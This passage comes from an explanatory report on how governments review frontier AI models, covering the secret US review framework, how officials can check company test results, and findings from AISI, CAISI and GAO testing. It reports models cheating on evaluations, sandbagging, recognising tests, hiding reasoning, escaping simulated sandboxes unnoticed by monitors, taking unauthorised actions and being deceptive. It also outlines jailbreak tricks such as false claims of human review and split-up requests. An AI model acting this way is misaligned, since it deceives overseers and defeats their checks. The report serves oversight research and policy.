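A developer that has not seen the framework can't plan a launch around it or judge what security it would need. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, and that smaller and open-source developers had been largely excluded from the discussions. Forlini's sources did mention some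 smaller companies at the August meeting.

A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others urged the administration to develop the framework openly as well as publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compared AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Bank regulation is only partly open, however, since regulators publish the rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

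Customers also have to plan around the government's rules. Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, said that his small company, which makes software for litigators, lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June. He had to consider moving engineers from new products to backup systems in case it lost access again. He argued that a business can cope with strict rules but "cannot plan around rules it cannot see." He also didn't know whether his competitors were among the roughly 100 organisations that reportedly received covered models early. But publishing the framework might help him less than he hopes, because the government acted in June under export-control law, which the framework may not cover.

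Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no way to find out if it did. Even if the review is honest, outsiders cannot tell whether its partners were chosen fairly.

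Some proposals would leave the sensitive parts secret. Liu suggests that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She also wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though Liu acknowledges that the extra assessment would take time. In an August letter on Kirsten Gillibrand's website (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators went further and called for a public framework based on a statute. In the meantime, they wanted an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy within 30 days.

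### The records lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework to four federal agencies. The act lets anyone request government records but allows agencies to withhold some kinds. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, saying it wanted the framework's text, the participants and the rules for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

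The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the conversation. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

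On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. The records total 60 pages and consist of the framework, the 28 messages about trusted partners and a draft executive order dated 24 May. The government withheld the messages partly to protect confidential business information. It cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the scheme, but withheld it as privileged.

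To justify withholding the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, so the government's use of it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken carelessly, or somebody may have classified the framework later. Courts have generally not let agencies use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide rules they apply, although the privilege for presidential communications may be broader.

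Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government said none of the 60 pages had such a part. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

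## How a government body can check a company's findings

A company's report can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose Calder tells CAISI that its own testers found nothing alarming in Wren. Before relying on that, officials would want to know whether Calder ran the tests it describes, whether it reported all the results, whether the tests could have found the danger, and whether customers use the same version of Wren that Calder tested.

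| What to check | Useful evidence | What known agreements provide |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the tests it describes | Logs, raw transcripts, repeat runs | Officials get the model, so they can repeat tests if they also have the questions. A right to logs or transcripts is not disclosed. |
| It passed on all the results | A list of tests made in advance, complete records, private interviews with staff | Not disclosed |
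| The tests could have found the danger | A reduced-safeguard model, the officials' own tests, enough time and computing power | CAISI and AISI have both received reduced-safeguard models. A minimum testing period is not disclosed. |
| The released model is the one tested | A fingerprint of the model, a record of later changes, tests after release | CAISI's agreements cover tests after release. A fingerprint is not disclosed. |

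When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it did not mention logs, transcripts or any way of confirming a model's identity.

### Whether the company ran the tests

A transcript records what the testers asked, what the model wrote and which commands it ran. Without one, a score can be misleadingly high or low. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing what the testers meant to measure, perhaps by finding a copy of the answer that they forgot to delete. Its score then overstates its skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A model can also fail a task because the testing software crashed, which makes its score too low.

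Officials can check a score by running the test again with the same questions, tools and time limit. They should expect the scores to differ somewhat, because a model doesn't always respond to the same prompt in the same way. If Calder reports that Wren solved 2 of 40 hacking tasks and CAISI gets 4, chance could easily explain the gap. If CAISI gets 12, chance probably doesn't explain it, although Calder may simply have used a shorter time limit.

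### Whether the company passed on all the results

Missing results are harder to check because officials can't rerun a test that Calder never mentioned. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient, so that there is a record of it even if the results are unwelcome. Calder could likewise send CAISI a list of planned tests before starting them. CAISI could then compare the list with Calder's records of computing time, since a long test uses a lot of it.

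Officials can use private interviews to learn about results that nobody passed on to them. Boeing employees knew about the alarming simulator test of 2012, and an FAA official might have learned of it by asking them about such tests.

An honest company can also leave something out by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. Anthropic found three and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

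Those incidents were unintended actions rather than misuse, but a company could lose track of a misuse result in the same way. Preparing to show records to an outsider led Anthropic to find something its own search had missed. An outsider who sees only the finished report is much less likely to uncover an omission. METR was in that position in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's own document.

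### Whether the tests could have found the danger

A model can score low because testers failed to draw out its abilities, so officials need a version with reduced safeguards, their own questions and plenty of computing power. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

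Tests also go out of date. AISI measures cyber ability partly by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. Those tests had a limit of 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers thought the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of their tests.

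### Whether the released model is the one tested

A developer can show that two copies of a model are identical by computing a *fingerprint* of each, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from all the weights. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the string. If Calder gave CAISI the fingerprint of the version it tested and later published the weights, anyone could check for a match. But if Calder kept the weights on its own computers, CAISI would have to compute the fingerprint there or trust the one Calder supplied. A match also wouldn't show whether the filters around the model were the same, because Calder can change those without changing the weights.

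A cruder method is to ask the tested model and the released one the same questions and compare their answers. Officials can do this through an ordinary customer account. They might notice a large change in ability, but they could struggle to tell whether new weights or a stricter filter caused it.

Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. After testing Mythos Preview before its release, AISI received a newer *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model at a particular stage of its development, and found it better at hacking. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anyone who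 relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

### What a clean report is worth

A worked example shows how much these checks can matter. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. The developer's tests catch the danger 70% of the time, and they raise a false alarm for 10% of safe models. If the developer honestly reports that its tests found nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

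(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. The tests miss 60 of the dangerous models and correctly clear 720 of the 800 safe ones. That makes 780 clean reports, of which 60 are wrong.

If companies withhold half their bad results and report those models as clean, 70 of the 140 dangerous models that the tests caught get clean reports, as do 40 of the 80 safe models that the tests flagged. This raises the total to 890 clean reports, of which 130 are for dangerous models, so the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous rises to 14.6%.

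If a government body reruns a company's tests and gets the same results the company did, it discovers all 110 withheld alarms. When the rerun confirms a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous returns to 7.7%, the same as with honest reporting. It doesn't fall further, because the rerun misses the same 60 dangerous models as the original tests.

The government needs a different test to find some of those 60. Suppose its test catches 60% of dangerous models, also flags 10% of safe ones, and makes errors that are independent of the company's. It catches 36 of the 60 and misses 24. It also clears 648 of the 720 safe models. Of the 672 models that pass both tests, 24 are dangerous, or 3.6%.

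| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No tests | 20% |
| Clean report from an honest company | 7.7% |
| Clean report from a company that withholds half its bad results | 14.6% |
| The same report, plus a clean government rerun | 7.7% |
| Clean report from an honest company, plus a clean result on a different government test | 3.6% |
| Clean report from a company that withholds half its bad results, plus a clean result on a different government test | 7.1% |

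Repeating a company's test reveals whether it hid the results, but officials need a different test to find dangers that the company's test missed. The last row suggests that officials with time for just one test should usually write their own. Even when the company is hiding results, a different test does slightly better here than a rerun, although it detects fewer dangers than the company's tests do. But a different test wouldn't show officials that the company had lied, which they might want to know before trusting its next report.

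The example simplifies real testing. Nobody knows how often a test for biological weapons risks detects a dangerous model, because there is no set of known dangerous models to try it on. A rerun may also catch a danger that the company's testers missed by chance. The errors of two tests may not be independent, especially if the same consultants wrote both.

### What government testers found in 2024 and 2025

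The joint American and British tests of late 2024 mainly compared new models with older ones. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then, before its release, OpenAI's o1. AISI published an account of the o1 tests on 18 December. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public hacking exercises. The model solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models in the comparison. Since the exercises were public, o1's training data might have included some of the solutions.

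By 2025 the testers were searching for weaknesses that companies could fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to the product, then attacked the released version in July. It found two new flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI then combined them with a trick for taking over an AI agent's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

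That is a good example of what a different test can add, because the attack needed both conventional hacking and knowledge of AI agents. But it threatened the product's users rather than the general public, so it doesn't show how well CAISI can detect whether a model gives help with mass-casualty weapons.

During joint testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards, AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Its testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which are methods that work on almost any forbidden question. They also found faults in how OpenAI had set up its products that could have let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. Other testing of these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, so AISI's contribution might still have been needed even if that testing had run longer.

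OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep trying where a real attacker might have lost access. By the end of the testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The warnings would help against someone using one account for weeks, but perhaps less against someone who spread the attempts across many accounts.

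Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In one attack, testers falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed the material, and the classifier let it through. In others, they disguised harmful requests with codes or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that method. The testers also built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked.

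Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. But Anthropic didn't state how many weaknesses the testers found or how long each took to find, so readers can't use its account to estimate how many remained. NIST endorsed both companies' accounts as describing concrete security improvements. This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the improvements, but it is weaker evidence that they included the worst findings.

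### Published tests of 2026 models

Most of the 2026 results AISI has published for named models concern hacking. It tested GPT-5.5 on 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model had to break into a system or defeat some protection to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The Decoder reports that the model succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at the "expert" level and 99% at the "practitioner" level just below it.

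In July AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The assessment helps compare models from different countries, but it doesn't help anyone check what an American developer has told CAISI about its own model.

On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built after consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. Its designers didn't plant a route through it because AISI wanted to see whether a model could discover and exploit one by itself (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

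GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

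Twelve successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78% (0.78^12 is roughly 5%). Even at that rate, an attacker could afford several failures at $50 an attempt. Sol's failures show that the range was hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next.

The result is only a limited guide to real attacks, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the test supports OpenAI's decision in September to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical, because AISI ran its own test on a network that OpenAI hadn't designed and found the danger that OpenAI had reported.

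The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Two models succeeded in every completed run, so AISI will need a harder range to measure their successors. AISI expects to test other companies' models too, but its December results cover only OpenAI's.

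A government body that gets access to one model isn't guaranteed access to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, although it later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

A government can also test a public chatbot without asking anyone. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public on 18 November, describes two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and a physical attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

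Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to a scenario. In under 12 hours, each platform produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, with specific targets and methods. GAO checked these through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, and GAO thought this would otherwise take weeks or months.

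In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO bypassed them each time with common techniques. Similarly, AISI reported in December 2025 that every system it had tested was still vulnerable, although its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes for the previous generation of models.

A company can't prepare for a covert test, as it could for one arranged under an agreement. Officials also know they are testing the right version, because they use the same one as everybody else. But covert testing can begin only after release, and officials can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous capability or its safeguards are blocking it.

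Readers also can't tell from the results which company has the weakest safeguards. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and tested only two in each scenario, so a difference between them could come from luck or the tester's skill. Neither scenario involved biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, where developers have concentrated their strongest filters. GAO's success is therefore better evidence about ordinary safeguards than about those that protect against a pandemic. The companies generally said they would continue to improve safety.

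### Models that recognise a test

All these tests are less informative if models behave differently when they realise they are being tested. Developers call this realisation *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong article, collects Anthropic's figures for four models. The company examined the models' internal activity during automated checks of their behaviour, looking for cases where a model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

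The figures come from checks for misalignment, so the rate in tests for weapons knowledge could differ. They also don't show how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction. A government would need this information most, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting it. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

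Models may also be able to tell when they are talking to government testers rather than a customer. In an experiment it described in April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

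In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the models had been trained better or had recognised the test. Better training should also improve behaviour outside tests, but recognising a test might not.

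Making a test safer can make it easier for a model to recognise as a test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested, before Astra's release, whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. AISI had other language models simulate the whole environment to protect outsiders. Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A simulated internet may contain small inconsistencies that the real one doesn't, so a model might behave well there only because it had noticed them. It is harder to attribute Astra's attacks to its having recognised the test.

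A misuse test could make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are if the model detects that it is being tested. It may then refuse a tester posing as a poisoner but help a real poisoner whose requests sound more natural.

### Models that do badly on purpose

AISI has published an experiment on how well testers can detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which did badly on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. AISI evaluated ten detection methods, and the second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Questioning the models worked poorly because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one.

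Further training recovered the hidden ability more effectively. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct solution was enough to restore its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since an attacker with a stolen copy could also train it.

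Sandbagging weakens the case for combining tests, because a model that hides its ability from the company may hide it from the government as well. In the example with 1,000 models, the company tested honestly but missed 60 dangerous ones. Suppose 30 of those were sandbagging and would do so in any test. The government's different test would catch 18 of the other 30, leaving 42 dangerous models among the 690 with two clean results. A model with two clean results would then have a 6.1% chance of being dangerous, compared with 3.6% without sandbagging.

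A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. When Astra breaks into Zero Energy 12 times, officials can be fairly sure it has the ability, provided they have checked the transcripts for cheating. When a model fails, they have to consider whether it tried. Sandbagging and test recognition therefore cast the most doubt on results that show no dangerous ability, which are the ones a company would most like a government to accept.

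### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs that the model is cheating, sandbagging or aware that it is being tested. The prospects for this method looked fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to. But in May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing models before release might become harder.

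AISI then tracked this in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down could also decide to fail a test and leave no sign of that decision in the transcript.

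Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when AISI explicitly told them to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The test didn't measure how often models omit things unprompted.

Another experiment tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

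AISI still considers monitoring useful. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. But if the reasoning reveals less, a right to see raw transcripts will be less useful to a government than it would have been a year earlier. Officials could rely more on training the model further to bring out hidden abilities, but they would need either its weights or a way to train it on the developer's computers. No public description of the CAISI agreements mentions that kind of access.

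## What happens when a company declines or a test finds danger

Government testers can find a real danger in a model and have no power to act on it. What happens next depends on how free the company is to ignore them, and "voluntary" can refer to several kinds of freedom.

### Four meanings of "voluntary"

A company may be free to join an arrangement, leave it, choose what it hands over, and ignore the findings, or it may have only some of these freedoms. Executive Order 14110, for example, required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but they could do little testing, report it accurately, and launch the model anyway.

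A company could also freely join an agreement that takes away its other freedoms. For example, Calder could voluntarily sign a contract promising not to launch Wren until CAISI was satisfied. Launching before then would breach the contract.

As far as outsiders can tell, companies are free to join or leave the CAISI agreements and to ignore the findings. It is less clear how freely they can choose what to hand over.

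Companies can face government pressure to take part in reviews even when participation is voluntary. Meta was free to stay out of government reviews in June 2026, but officials kept emailing to press it to join. A company that sells to federal agencies, or needs their permission for something else, may decide that refusing isn't worth the trouble.

### When testers and the developer disagree

Suppose CAISI's testers conclude, three weeks before Wren's launch, that Wren would give a novice serious help towards making a nerve agent. Calder's chemists disagree because they think Wren's answers are no better than a textbook's and a novice would still fail at the hardest steps. Both sides could be sincere, since the three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic couldn't agree on whether the model helped them at all.

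Under a CAISI agreement, the testers could show Calder the worrying answers, recommend a stronger filter and offer to test again. They could also ask other agencies for a second opinion and warn the White House. Calder could take the advice, run a human uplift trial to settle the argument, or launch Wren on schedule. If the two sides never agreed, Wren would still go on sale. CAISI's best remaining option would be to publish its objection, but it is unclear whether the agreement would allow that.

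Executive Order 14409 created a review that covers only hacking, so it would not help CAISI. If the danger had been hacking, the NSA could have designated Wren a covered frontier model, and hospitals and banks could have started fixing their systems before the public launch. But the order gives officials no power to block the model after the review, so they would have to find that power in another law.

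The EU's AI Act leaves a developer much less freedom. Companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Calder could offer its own remedy, which the Commission could make binding, or challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

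The fine might not change Calder's decision. If its turnover was $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million. Even with a 50% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be $30 million, less than the $50 million in sales it would lose from a month's delay. But losing the European market could cost far more.

The Commission would be in a weaker position three weeks before the launch than the day after it, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It might also not know about CAISI's finding. Calder could avoid the Act by not offering Wren in Europe, which would not stop an attacker in Ohio.

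### The White House commitments of 2023

If officials can't compel a developer to act, they depend on it to keep its promises. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangers, sharing information about risks with governments and one another, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House created no system for monitoring compliance.

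*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company. They gave a point only when they found evidence in the company's own public documents, which they collected up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

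The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Only seven companies earned the point for attacking their own models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks listed in the commitment, including biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute.

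Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% on three questions about whether they stored the weights securely, looked for insider threats and limited access to staff who needed it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9% elsewhere in the paper. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which they list as scoring 0% but give 100% in their table of results.

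These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, or it could publish an impressive security policy and ignore it. The researchers acknowledge that the companies had not promised to publish any evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

The scores can also be too generous or too harsh because of how the White House wrote the commitments. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helps explain the 92% average for that commitment. Some companies that mostly didn't develop models lost points for not protecting model weights. The original commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, but the researchers scored each company on its flagship model.

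The study is good evidence that outsiders couldn't confirm many of the promises after more than a year, but weak evidence that companies broke them. It also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it had no comparison group of companies that made no promises.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers had such a comparison group when they studied an older promise by American chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care and made its members adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association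 required no outside check, and in the programme's first decade it expelled nobody for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

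When the programme began, members polluted more than average for their type of business. In the main comparison, they then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They therefore found no evidence that the programme helped, and only tentative evidence that it did harm.

Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large improvement even though companies that had made no promises were doing at least as well. An AI company's progress since signing a commitment can mislead in the same way.

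One problem with the study is that companies chose whether to join. If companies whose pollution was hardest to reduce joined in the hope of getting help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. Political pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead its owner to join without directly changing the pollution from its plant in Louisiana. Even with this correction, they found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar non-members.

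King and Lenox suggested that such programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The American nuclear power industry had a similar arrangement. Its safety institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. CAISI is an informed outsider, but it cannot impose penalties and has no regulator to refer companies to.

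The comparison with AI is imperfect. Responsible Care had about 160 members by 1996, and most of the public couldn't tell one chemical company from another. There are only about five frontier AI developers, all famous, so each has more of its own reputation to lose. But chemical companies had to publish their emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of how much dangerous help each AI model gives, so a similar study of the CAISI agreements would be very difficult.

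### When a company stops itself

Companies sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

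Those tests were for misalignment, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done if GPT-6.1 had behaved perfectly but been able to provide dangerous information about nerve agents. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability is a closer example. In both cases the company acted on its own judgement, so neither shows what a company does when government testers see a danger that the company doesn't.

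### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the government and a developer did disagree about a danger, and the government won. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the widely available version of its Mythos 5 model. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick told Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed restricting.

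The letter left Americans free to use both models, but it covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which this method found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The method came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment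 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Commerce Department did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, so the public had mainly Anthropic's account of the evidence. If that account is right, the danger was small. But officials may have known something they didn't share with the company, or worried that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one.

Government testers had examined Fable before its launch. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Cooperating with the testers didn't protect the company when officials reacted to a new report three days after the launch. The rest of the government, like developers, is free to ignore CAISI's findings.

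The department relaxed the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 27 June that Anthropic could resume supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but that Fable 5 remained restricted. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government.

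Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government the power to block models, using a fair and open process based on technical facts.

### OpenAI's restricted launch

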